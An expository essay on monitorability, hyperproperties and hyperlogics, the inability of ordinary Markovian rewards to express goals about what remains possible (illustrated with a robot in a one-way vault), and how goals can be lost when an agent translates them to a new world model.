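*Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two standards for monitoring properties of single runs. A fully adequate monitor reports every satisfaction and every violation. A partially adequate monitor never gives a wrong verdict and reports either all violations or all satisfactions. "The first reading is risky" meets the full standard. "The plant never explodes" meets only the partial standard, because a monitor can detect an explosion but cannot confirm that none will ever happen. "Every request eventually gets an answer" meets neither,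 because no finite part of a run can show whether it is true.

Properties of the branching structure are harder to monitor. A single log is enough to refute "every interaction starts with a query" if one interaction in it starts with something else. But no log is enough to confirm or refute AG EF safe, because any log could have come from a system that can always still reach safety, or from one where a branch not taken in this run leads to a state with no path to safety.

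Observing several runs helps somewhat. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) considers a server with the rule that if it can receive a query, it cannot also close the connection. One run that begins with a query and another that begins with a closure together refute this rule, because both runs start from the same state. A second rule is that after a query, a server that can answer cannot also allocate more memory. One run with a query and an answer, and another with a query and an allocation, do not refute it, since the query may have led to different states in the two runs. The driver at the fork has the same problem, because the logs ab and ac do not show that both roads were ever open together. If queries are deterministic, the two runs do refute the second rule, and the paper argues that many real systems are deterministic for some of their actions.

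A finite set of runs can show that an option exists but not that one is missing, because the next run might take it. Achilleos and colleagues describe earlier work that enlarges the log to record which steps could have happened at a state as well as the step that did.

### Chance that decides early or late

Comparing models by their statistics under every possible way of acting still misses one difference between them. For example, a ship drifts near rocks, and its instruments read "risky". The crew can wait, which changes nothing, or steer, which ends in either "safe" or "aground".

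- *Late model*: the rudder responds with probability 0.9 at the moment when the crew steers.
- *Early model*: one step before the first "risky" reading, the rudder cable either held, with probability 0.9, or broke. Nobody on board can tell which. If it held, steering always works, and if it broke, steering never does.

These two models are the timing pair. The goal "whenever the reading is risky, safety is still reachable", or AG(risky → EF safe), is true in the late model, where steering can lead to "safe". It is false in the early model, because a ship with a broken cable also reads "risky" and nothing the crew does will save it.

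The two models give the same data with the same probabilities under every policy. Until the crew steers, the observations in both are "start" followed by readings of "risky", so any policy, even a randomized one, steers at a given moment with the same probability in both. Waiting reveals nothing about the cable, so the chance that it held is still 0.9, and steering succeeds with probability 0.9 in either model. Yet a crew that believes the early model should be only 90 per cent confident that safety is reachable, while a crew that believes the late model should be certain.

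There is a good case for ignoring the difference. In *Branching vs. Linear Time*, Vardi (2011) proposes three principles for comparing processes: two processes differ only if some surrounding system can reveal the difference, the description of a process must specify everything relevant about its behaviour, and everything observable must appear in its inputs and outputs. From these he concludes that the linear view is right, and he derives a single trace-based equivalence for transducers, a classical kind of machine that turns inputs into outputs. On this view, the closed junction is badly described because its labels leave out the barrier.

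Lamport reaches a similar position from the user's side. In his later comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he considers the claim that a bank's customer should be *able* to withdraw money from a cash machine. He says mere possibility is too weak, since a meteorite strike would also make it possible to get money out. The customer wants pressing the right buttons to produce the money, which is a claim about runs. Lamport thinks possibility properties are useful only for checking a model. For example, a model of the cash machine is wrong if it does not allow anyone to press a button.

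Recording attempts in this way distinguishes the two models in the trap pair. Suppose the log includes "operator presses shutdown", and a press always works on a sound valve. Then a press followed by another reading of "risky" occurs only in the plant with a trap. But recording attempts doesn't distinguish the two models in the timing pair, which already record the attempt to steer and still agree on every trace and every frequency.

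Vardi could accept this and deny that anything is lost. He would be right about a crew choosing between waiting and steering, because the same policy is best under both models. One reply is that his second principle requires the modeller to know in advance what is relevant. If the goal is that safety stays reachable, the relevant fact about a state is whether safety is reachable from it. A modeller who includes that fact in the labels can match models by their traces and keep the goal, but must work out the branching structure first, and an agent that has just adopted a better map has only the labels from its old one.

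A second reply concerns which surroundings to allow. Abramsky (1987) treated observation equivalence as a matter of testing, with tests that can copy a process in mid-run. Suppose we copy the ship at a "risky" reading and steer both copies. In the late model, both copies reach safety with probability 0.81, exactly one does with probability 0.18, and both run aground with probability 0.01. In the early model, either both reach safety or both run aground. A ship can't be copied, and Vardi rejects many tests as too strong, but a program can be stopped, saved and restarted many times from the same point.

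In the early model, the crew could also benefit from instruments it does not yet have. If it could inspect the cable, it would know not to steer in the one case in ten, and could wait for a tow. In the late model there is nothing to inspect. Whether an inspection is worth paying for therefore depends on which model is true. The crew cannot find that out by waiting and steering.

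## Properties of whole sets of traces

Some goals depend on a whole set of runs. Suppose a clinic promises that nobody in the waiting room can work out a patient's diagnosis from the screen on the wall, and that the average wait is under an hour. If each run is one visit, you can't tell from the log of a single visit whether the clinic keeps either promise. The average can be under an hour even if one wait is long, and a message on the screen reveals a diagnosis only if patients with other diagnoses never get the same message.

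*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such goals. It defines a *trace property* as a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, and a system has the hyperproperty if its complete set of traces is one of those sets. All traces are infinite, because a run that ends counts as repeating its final state forever.

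### Secrets, averages and deadlines

Many examples of these properties come from computer security. *Noninterference* requires that the commands of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance see. For every trace of the system, there must be a trace with the same public events and no secret inputs. Whether one trace is acceptable therefore depends on which other traces the system has.

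Secrecy of this kind cannot be a trace property. A system that has a trace property still has it after we remove some of its runs, because the remaining traces all belong to the set that defines the property. But removing runs can destroy secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the bit is, so an observer can't deduce the bit from the output. If we remove the runs that output a fixed 0 or 1, the program always outputs the secret. The goal EF safe also fails if we remove every run that reaches safety, so it is a hyperproperty but not a trace property.

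A requirement on an average can be a trace property or a hyperproperty. "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because quick runs can make up for a slow one. Clarkson and Schneider define this mean on the set of all response times, so a time counts once however many runs it occurs in. To account for how often long waits occur, a clinic would need to record probabilities in the states, which Clarkson and Schneider also allow.

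"Every patient is eventually seen" is a trace property, but it allows waits of any length. *Promptness* is a property of the whole set of runs. It requires a single deadline that holds on every run, without fixing that deadline in advance. If every visit ends in an appointment, each one meets some deadline, so promptness can fail only if the waits across the whole set have no upper bound.

### What the trace set leaves out

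Whether a system has a hyperproperty depends only on its trace set, so two models with the same trace set have the same hyperproperties. The definition uses infinite traces, but in models with finitely many steps out of each state, the finite traces determine the infinite ones. An agent that matches such models by their traces therefore keeps its goals about secrecy, averages and deadlines, as long as the labels record everything these goals refer to.

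For the same reason, no hyperproperty can separate the two plants of the trap pair when the traces record only labels.

Clarkson and Schneider nevertheless describe hyperproperties as complete. Once we model systems as sets of traces, every property of systems is a hyperproperty by definition, and they know of no kind of system that cannot be modelled this way. They model a labelled transition system by putting both the state and the label into each entry of a trace, which makes even a definition of secrecy based on bisimulation a hyperproperty. They add that this would not work if the entries held only labels. Their claim of completeness therefore doesn't help the plant's operators, whose instruments never report the state of the valve.

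### Two readings of "always possibly safe"

With only labels to go on, "safety always remains possible" can mean two different things:

- *History reading*: at every moment of every run, some allowed run with the same labels up to that moment is safe then or later.
- *State reading*: at every moment of every run, some continuation from the state which that run has reached leads to safety.

The history reading is Lamport's definition of possibility applied to labels, and it is a hyperproperty. The state reading is AG EF safe.

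The two readings can differ when several states share a history, such as "start, risky". The history reading requires that safety be reachable from at least one of those states, while the state reading requires that it be reachable from all of them. The state reading therefore implies the history reading. In the trap pair, the history reading is true of both plants, but the state reading is true only of the plant without the trap. The readings agree if states with the same history never differ on whether safety is reachable, as when each history determines a single state.

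An inspector with only the log could use the history reading to report that nothing so far rules out a safe shutdown, but an operator who wants to be able to shut the plant down needs the state reading.

A finite set of unfinished logs cannot refute even the history reading, because each log might have an unseen continuation that reaches safety. Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties of this kind *liveness hyperproperties*. Two finite logs can, however, reveal a leak that refutes *observational determinism*, a strict form of secrecy. It requires any two runs that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same.

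### Formulas that name runs

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, proposed two logics for stating goals like these. In HyperLTL, a formula begins with quantifiers over runs, ∀π for "on every run π" and ∃π for "on some run π". An LTL formula follows, in which each label carries the name of the run it refers to, and time passes in step on all the named runs. For a system with one public input and one public output, observational determinism is

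∀π. ∀π′. (in_π ↔ in_π′) → G (out_π ↔ out_π′)

This means that any two runs with the same public input at the start have the same public output at every moment.

HyperCTL\* also allows quantifiers after a temporal operator. A quantifier in that position ranges over the runs that start from the current state of the most recently named run. With this, we can write the goal AG EF safe as

∀π. G ∃π′. F safe_π′

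This means that at every moment of every run π, some run π′ from the state π has reached eventually reaches a safe state. The stuck state makes the formula false in the plant with the trap. Moving the second quantifier to the front gives the HyperLTL formula ∀π. ∃π′. G F safe_π′, which requires only that some run be safe infinitely often. Both plants satisfy it, because each has a run that shuts down and stays safe.

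CTL\* can state AG EF safe, so that goal alone doesn't require HyperCTL\*. But CTL\* can consider only one run at a time. Clarkson and colleagues show this with the formula AAφ. Its second quantifier replaces the run that the first one introduced, so φ cannot compare the two runs.

They also give a HyperCTL\* formula that has no HyperLTL equivalent. Their program makes two choices in a row. The first determines whether a public variable l will be 0 or 1, and the second makes no difference. The formula is ∀π. X ∀π′. X (l_π ↔ l_π′), where X means "at the next moment", and it means that the value of l is settled after the first choice. If we replace l by "north", the formula is true at the closed junction, where the destination is settled on arrival at the fork, and false at the open junction. The two junctions have the same traces, so every HyperLTL formula has the same truth value at both,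 and none can be equivalent to this formula.

Some goals require both a comparison of runs and an open choice. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics*, mention the requirement that a system be able to generate a secret. It holds if a run can reach a point where it branches into two continuations that look the same to the public but differ in the secret. A secret ballot needs something similar whenever a voter is in the booth:

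∀π. G (booth_π → ∃π′. (X (yes_π ↔ ¬yes_π′) ∧ G (public_π ↔ public_π′)))

Whichever way the voter goes on to vote, another continuation from the same state has the opposite vote and the same public record. A hyperproperty could require only that every run have a counterpart with the opposite vote and the same public record. That could be true even if a party official had secretly marked each ballot before the voter came in, which would leave voters no choice even though their votes were secret.

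### Runs and knowledge

An older way to reason about secrets uses what an observer knows. *Epistemic temporal logic* adds an operator K to temporal logic. Kφ is true at a moment of a run if φ is true at that moment on every run that has looked the same to the observer so far. In this logic, the history reading of possibility is that G ¬K ¬F safe holds on every run, which means that an observer who sees all the labels never knows that the run will not reach safety.

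Clarkson and colleagues reported that HyperLTL can express everything that LTL with K can, under a semantics in which a quantifier over runs can also introduce labels that the model does not mention. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, found that HyperLTL cannot do this under the standard semantics. They proved that HyperCTL\* and KCTL\*, which is CTL\* with K, can each state goals that the other cannot, even for finite models.

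Two formulas show the difference between the logics.

- HyperLTL can require two runs such that p is true on one of them up to a moment when it is false on the other, and the two agree about p ever after. KCTL\* cannot state this because it cannot impose a requirement on two runs together over a stretch of time.
- LTL with K can require that an observer who never sees p nevertheless comes to know, at some moment after the start, that p is false. If the observer sees nothing except the passing of time, this means that p is false on every run at that moment. HyperCTL\* cannot state it because a formula names a fixed number of runs, and the model may have more.

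For the second formula, Bozzelli and colleagues built an infinite sequence of pairs of models, with the formula false in one model of each pair and true in the other. No HyperCTL\* formula shorter than n separates the n-th pair. Roughly, a short formula leaves at least one run unnamed, and the models are built so that such a formula has the same truth value in both.

They then extended HyperCTL\* to cover both kinds of goal. The extension adds operators for the past and a general quantifier, ∃ᴳ, that ranges over all runs from the start of the model and not only those through the current state. In this logic, the two readings of "always possibly safe" differ in the quantifier and one added condition:

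- state reading: ∀x. G ∃y. F safe_y
- history reading: ∀x. G ∃ᴳy. (x and y have had the same labels so far ∧ F safe_y)

Bisimilar models satisfy the same formulas of HyperCTL\*, KCTL\* and this extension. Finite models that are not bisimilar differ on some CTL formula, so these logics can't distinguish any two finite models that CTL can't. They differ from CTL only in which goals a single formula can express across all models.

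Logicians have since built many stronger languages. Coenen and colleagues studied a logic that can express whether two moments on different runs are equally far from the start. It can also express knowledge, and they proved that it is strictly more expressive than HyperCTL\*, even for goals that bisimulation preserves. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the languages that are evaluated on trace sets. One of them, HyperQPTL, adds quantifiers over labels to HyperLTL. It can state promptness, which HyperLTL cannot, and it also covers LTL with K. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) proves that a weaker logic, which can compare moments on different runs but cannot quantify over labels, is strictly more expressive than LTL with K.

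A more recent logic, Hyper²LTL, can quantify over sets of traces. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) notes that it can express common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a finite model satisfies a given Hyper²LTL formula. Such an algorithm exists for HyperLTL, though according to Finkbeiner its complexity grows by a further exponential with each switch between ∀ and ∃.

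### Choosing a reading for a goal

The choice between the two approaches depends on which other runs count as showing each "could" or "possible" in the goal. If any run with the same record counts, the goal is a hyperproperty. HyperLTL or one of its extensions is well suited to expressing it, and matching models by their traces preserves it. If only runs from the same state count, the goal needs CTL, or HyperCTL\* if it also compares runs. Matching models by their traces may not preserve such a goal, but matching them by bisimulation will.

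If it is hard to choose between the history and state readings, it helps to consider two states with the same record, only one of which has a way out. Someone who would be content in either state wants the history reading, and someone who would mind being in the one without a way out wants the state reading. Secrecy from an onlooker calls for the history reading, because the onlooker sees only the record. A hiker who wants to be able to turn back needs the state reading, because it doesn't help that another hiker with an identical log still can.

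## Why a reward for what happens cannot ask for what could happen

The logics of the previous sections can state the hiker's wish to be able to turn back. Programmers who train agents usually state goals with numbers instead. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high total reward. Its environment consists of states, actions, a starting state, and a transition function τ, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. The programmer adds a reward function R, which is a table with a number R(s, a) for each state s and action a. A run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … then has the score

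G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average score of the runs it produces, weighted by their probabilities. These values rank all policies, and the agent looks for one that ranks high.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey it without ever going back, so rewarding it for returning would be a mistake. Rewarding it for staying near the start would discourage journeys that the instruction allows. They trace the difficulty to a philosophical distinction between categorical facts, about what is the case, and modal facts, about what could or could not be the case. "Nothing travels faster than light" is categorical, while "nothing can travel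 faster than light" is modal and is a stronger claim. By this standard, LTL formulas are not modal because they describe what occurs on a run, even though logicians class LTL as a modal logic.

### Rewards that depend on the transitions

Skalse and Abate define a *modal reward* as a function R◇(s, a, τ). Like an ordinary reward, it gives a number for taking action a in state s, but the number may also depend on the whole transition function τ. For example, it can give an agent 1 for reaching a goal state and −1 for entering any state from which, under τ, it cannot get back to the start.

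An ordinary reward imitates a modal one in an environment if both rank all policies in the same order there, even if the numbers differ. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match, rather than only the best policy, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, such as a robot's. The reward therefore has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too.

They call an ordinary reward *contingently equivalent* to a modal one if both rank policies the same way under one particular transition function, and *robustly equivalent* if both do so under every transition function on the same states and actions. A modal reward is *vacuous* if some ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it. For example, a modal reward that doubles all its values whenever a certain door is open is vacuous, because doubling does not change the ranking.

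Their theorem has two parts:

1. For every modal reward and every transition function, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to the modal one.
2. Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to it.

To prove the first part, fix τ and set R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ). This depends only on s and a, so it is an ordinary table. The second part holds by definition, because a modal reward is called vacuous exactly when it has a robust equivalent. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular modal reward lacks a robust equivalent. Showing that requires two environments in which no single table gives both of the required rankings.

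### Three rooms and one door

A robot starts in a hall with a library on one side and a vault on the other. Its actions are "stay", "to hall", "to library" and "to vault". An action with no usable door leaves the robot where it is. The library door always works in both directions. In the *two-way house* the vault door does too, while in the *one-way house* the robot can enter the vault but cannot leave it.

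The robot's job is to dust. Each step of staying in the library earns 1, and each step of staying in the vault, where the dust is thicker, earns 2. The owner also wants the robot always to be able to return to the hall, so a modal reward subtracts 3 for each step in a room from which it cannot. Staying in the vault then earns 2 per step in the two-way house and −1 in the one-way house. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the first move, two simple policies have these values:

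| Policy | Two-way house | One-way house |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the library and stay | 9 | 9 |
| Go to the vault and stay | 18 | −9 |

The modal reward ranks the vault above the library in the first house and below it in the second, which no ordinary reward can do.

1. Under any table R, the first policy has the value R(hall, to library) + 9 × R(library, stay), and the second has the value R(hall, to vault) + 9 × R(vault, stay).
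2. Neither policy ever tries to leave the vault, so each produces the same run in both houses, and these formulas hold in both.
3. Whichever policy has the higher value in one house therefore has the higher value in the other.

The programmer has to choose between two mistakes. If the reward for the vault is 2, the robot will walk into the trap in the one-way house, and if it is −1, the robot will avoid a harmless room in the two-way house. Requiring only that the best policy be the right one in each house doesn't help. If staying in the vault is best in the two-way house, it scores at least as well as the library there, and therefore in the one-way house too.

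A reward table that also depends on the next state can penalise the robot for trying to leave the vault and failing, which happens only in the one-way house. A robot that stays and dusts never tries to leave, so it never receives the penalty.

This failure is worse than the one caused by matching models on their traces. The two houses have different traces because only the two-way house has runs that come back from the vault. An agent that compared the complete sets of runs would notice this. A reward doesn't capture the difference because it scores each policy only on the runs that policy produces.

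### Memory of the past does not help

Some goals cannot be expressed in a reward table because the table scores each step separately. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If always going north and always going east are both best policies, then so is a policy that goes north from some squares and east from others, because the table cannot make the best action in one square depend on the choice made in another. A reward that also depends on the first move can penalise every later change of direction.

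*Reward machines* add this kind of memory. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward machine as a finite automaton that reads the run, changes its internal state as it goes, and uses a different reward table in each internal state. An LTL formula can also serve as a goal. A run scores 1 if the formula is true of it and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is the probability that its run makes the formula true.

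Both methods score runs, so they must give the run "hall, then vault forever" the same score in both houses, as must any other function from runs to numbers. Taking more of the past into account makes no difference, because until the robot tries the door, its history contains nothing about whether the door would open.

The argument also covers goals that depend on the whole spread of outcomes, such as a high average with little variation, because each policy has the same spread in both houses. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen ways of stating goals, including reward tables, reward machines, LTL, long-run averages and combinations of several rewards. All seventeen rank policies using only the policies themselves and the runs they produce, so a fixed specification in any of them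 cannot reverse the order of the two policies between the houses.

### How to compare ways of stating goals

Subramani and colleagues count one way of stating goals as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled the question for all 289 ordered pairs of the ways they compared, and many of the differences they found are large. LTL, for example, cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each scores either 0 or 1. Another goal is to make a run happen with probability at least one half, with indifference to any further increase. No function from runs to numbers can express this goal, because a function that scores the run higher than the alternatives also scores a policy higher for making the run more likely.

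Their definition lets the programmer choose a new specification for each environment, which makes modal rewards exactly as expressive as ordinary tables. Any table is a modal reward that ignores τ, and by the first part of Skalse and Abate's theorem, for any modal reward and any environment, some table imitates that reward in that environment. This comparison only requires a suitable reward for each environment, but the house owner needs one reward that suits both houses.

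Alur and colleagues use the stricter standard. When they translate one kind of specification into another, they require every policy that is best under the new specification to be best under the old one, whatever the transition probabilities are. They show that discounted reward machines cannot replace all LTL goals in this sense if the environment stays unchanged, so even some goals about what happens cannot be translated this way.

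Abel and colleagues found that a fixed task, such as a list of acceptable policies, can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward suits them all. They conclude that the designer "must know precisely which environment" the agent will face. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a common reward if there is one. It computes how often, with discounting, each policy takes each action in each state, then looks for a reward table that satisfies the resulting inequalities. In the three-room example, these frequencies are the same in both houses for the two policies above, so the inequalities contradict each other.

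A related problem arises when an agent learns a reward from demonstrations or feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so that the agent acts wrongly in another. It proposes teaching in varied environments, which works if one true reward fits all of them and the feedback so far has not identified it. No such reward exists for the robot's goal, so a learner of ordinary rewards given feedback from both houses would find only that it cannot fit both.

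Many people in the field nevertheless accept Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. It proves that a reward and a discount, each depending only on the current step, can represent the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity. Under the fifth, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The first four alone guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history, namely the change in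 utility from each new step.

In each house a table represents the robot's goal, so its preferences there can satisfy all five axioms. The goal conflicts with an earlier assumption, that goals are preferences about histories and "make no reference to the environment", as Bowling and colleagues put it, because the history "to vault, stay, stay, …" is good in one house and bad in the other. The theorem does not apply to wishes of this kind, so it gives no reason to think the owner's wish irrational.

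*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to another restriction, which is that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must hold that all goals are comparable and can be measured on a single scale. The house owner could accept this too, since the example sets an exact exchange rate between dusting and being able to return.

### Adding "can return" to the state

A programmer may reply that the states are badly chosen. Suppose each state records both the room and whether the robot can return to the hall. An ordinary table can then give a reward of 2 for staying in the vault if the robot can return and −1 if it can't, which produces the right ranking in both houses. The formal results allow this. Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who observes more than the agent does and computes the reward from those observations. Decision theorists do something similar when they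 include the available options in the description of an outcome.

This solution requires someone to set the flags. If the transition function is known, a simple search can do this. It marks the hall, then repeatedly marks every state in which some action may lead to a marked state, until no more states can be marked. The unmarked states are the traps. Skalse and Abate object that this approach defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they do not know in detail. The objection is weaker for agents that learn a model of their environment, since they could run the search on the model, though the flags would then be only as accurate as the model.

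The flags also have to stay correct, which the reward does not ensure. Under some transition functions on the enlarged set of states, the flag is up in a vault that the robot cannot leave, and the table gives a reward of 2 per step there. By the theorem, no ordinary reward on the enlarged states is robustly equivalent to the owner's goal either. The flag works only if something outside the reward updates it whenever a door changes, and each further option that the owner cares about needs another flag.

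Skalse and Abate also give a reason for wanting a goal that adapts by itself. A simulator used to train a robot for the real world may contain mistakes. They suggest that "never enter a state from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable" would be a safer goal than "never enter an unsafe state", because it leaves a margin for risks that the simulator underestimates.

They sketch a way to learn such goals without a ready-made model. The agent has a main task and one or more side tasks, which they call *affordances*. Each side task is an ordinary reward with its own discount factor, and its best achievable value from a state measures how well the agent *could* do it from there. To keep the hall reachable, the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering the hall and has a discount factor close to 1. The main reward for each step is then multiplied by tanh(V), where V is the side task's best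 achievable value from the next state, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as V grows. In the one-way house, V is 0 in the vault, so dusting there earns no reward. In the two-way house, the robot can enter the hall on its next step, so V is at least 1 and dusting in the vault earns at least 76 per cent of its usual reward. The vault therefore ranks above the library in the two-way house and below it in the one-way house, as the owner wants.

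The agent learns the side tasks while it acts on the main one, using methods that can estimate the value of policies it is not following. Skalse and Abate expect the estimates to converge if the agent keeps exploring, but they leave implementation and testing to others. They also mention that the reward could depend on formulas in a probabilistic version of CTL, since an agent can estimate from experience whether such formulas are true. Research on penalising side effects has already produced particular modal rewards, often based on measures of which states remain reachable.

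To learn by experience that V is 0 in the vault, the robot has to go in and try the door. This is harmless in the simulator that Alur and colleagues assume, which can put the robot back in the hall. In a real one-way house, the robot would find out only after it was trapped.

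## What is lost when a goal is translated by matching predictions

A robot that discovers a one-way door has to carry its goal over to its improved model of the house. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment. His example is an agent that keeps a region at a fixed temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum theory, its new model may not include atoms, in which case the old goal no longer determines which states are good.

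### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc proposes a method for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a state, and that state produces an observation. A model consists of a table Tˣ for each action x, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state, and a table A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The new model may have different states from the old one, but the agent's actions and observations stay the same.

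Let U be the agent's utility function, which gives each old state a number. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility, written U∘φ, gives a new state s the average

(U∘φ)(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U(o),

where o runs over the old states. To choose φ, he adds a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other:

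- *Transitions*: go from a new state to the old model by φ, take action x there, and come back by φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts for x, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ.
- *Observations*: the old model should predict the right readings for the new states, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

The same two conditions apply with the models exchanged. This is an approximate version of bisimulation. De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the distribution that the model gives and q is the translated one. The divergence is 0 if p and q are the same and infinite if q assigns probability 0 to something that p gives positive probability. He sums the divergences over all states and actions and looks for the maps with the smallest total.

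He tested this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's program improved randomly chosen maps in small steps, and since it found several local optima, he reported the best of ten runs:

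| New cell | Old cell according to φ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 in the new right-hand cell and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect. De Blanc also remarks that mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old cells, but the new middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276.

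### Three kinds of match

The corridor goal concerns where the agent stands. The trap pair shows what happens to a goal about what remains possible if we give the plant's operator two actions, "wait" and "steer", where steering means trying to bring the plant to its safe condition. In the old model, the plant goes from "start" to the risky state, and steering then always works. In the new model, the valve is stuck from the outset with probability 0.1. When it is stuck, the instruments still read "risky", but steering changes nothing.

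Suppose first that the agent matches the models on data from one policy. In both models, an operator who always waits reads "start" and then "risky" forever with probability 1. The models therefore match perfectly on these data, but the data contain no information about steering.

To match on all policies, two models must give every sequence of observations the same probability under every sequence of actions. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a form of trace equivalence and finds that its relation to bisimulation depends on how much of the state the agent can observe. Matching on all policies distinguishes the two plants, because steering after the first "risky" reading leads to "safe" with probability 1 in the old model and 0.9 in the new one. It does not distinguish the timing pair, whose models differ only in when the chance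 event happens.

The strictest match goes state by state. In probabilistic bisimulation, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines it, matched states have the same observable features and the same probability of moving to each group of matched states. For decision problems this must hold for each action. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) repeats a definition that links this match to the one on all policies:

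1. Group the states by their labels.
2. Compare states by the probabilities of whole trajectories under every action sequence, recording at each step the group of the state.
3. Split any group whose members differ, and repeat the comparison with the new groups.

When no group splits any further, the groups are those of bisimulation. So matching on all policies loses information only because it stops after the first round.

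| Match | Goals it can lose |
|---|---|
| One policy's data | Any goal about actions which that policy never takes |
| All policies | Goals that depend on whether chance has already decided |
| State by state | Goals about the number of identical options |

De Blanc's criterion is a form of state-by-state matching, since it compares the models' predictions for every state and action, including actions the agent never takes. Exact bisimulation would match the two safe states, and it would match the old risky state with the new risky state in which the valve works. It would leave the starting states and the stuck state unmatched. De Blanc's method maps every state to something, because it minimizes the mismatch without requiring it to be zero.

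### A table or a formula

Even a state-by-state map can lose the goal, depending on how the programmer wrote it down. Suppose the operator wants safety to be reachable. In the old model, it is reachable from all three states, so the programmer stores the goal as a table with U = 1 for "start", "risky" and "safe", and the agent later translates the table.

The stuck state then gets the value 1 whichever map the agent uses, because each translated value is an average of old values, and here those are all 1. An old state with the value 0, such as "exploded", would not help much. The map could give the stuck state some weight there, but the instruments read "risky", so the observation condition penalises that weight.

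The mismatch does raise the total divergence. Suppose φ sends the stuck state wholly to the old risky state, and φ⁻¹ sends the old safe state wholly to the new safe state. When the agent steers from the stuck state, the translated prediction gives probability 0 to staying stuck, while the new model gives it probability 1, so the divergence is infinite. The search has to blur some states together to get a finite total, and no map brings the total down to zero. But U∘φ uses only the map, and the agent discards the total.

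The total is also above zero for the corridor, where the translation preserved the goal. It adds up mismatches over the whole model, so an agent that treats a high total as a warning cannot tell from it which goals the mismatches affect.

The alternative is to translate only the basic labels and evaluate the formula again:

1. Use φ to decide which new states count as safe.
2. Work out with the new transitions from which states a safe state is reachable.

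The second step returns "no" for the stuck state, so AG EF safe is false in the new model and the agent learns that its goal is in danger. Skalse and Abate proved that, under any single transition function, some ordinary reward matches a modal one, so compiling the formula into a table does no harm while the model stays the same.

Nobody can recover the formula from the table afterwards. In the old plant, wanting safety to be reachable produces the same table of ones as wanting nothing, so an observer who inferred the operator's goal from that table would conclude that the operator was indifferent.

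### When almost everything is possible

One difficulty with evaluating the formula again in the new model is that the possible actions may be different. In the old model, "some continuation" means some sequence of waiting and steering. Suppose the new model describes the operator's hand movements and the force on the valve. There are now thousands of possible actions at each step, and one of them might free the valve by hitting it at exactly the right spot. The formula then counts safety as reachable from the stuck state, though no operator would know how to get there.

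De Blanc avoids this problem by keeping the actions fixed, and leaves new sensors, new motors and time steps of a different length as open questions. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, match actions as well as states. They define a distance between states that lets an action in one state be matched with a similar action in the other, and use it to bound how much the best achievable values of two states can differ. Those values depend on the reward, so if the reward is the same in the stuck and the safe condition, the method may group the two together, and the goal is lost again.

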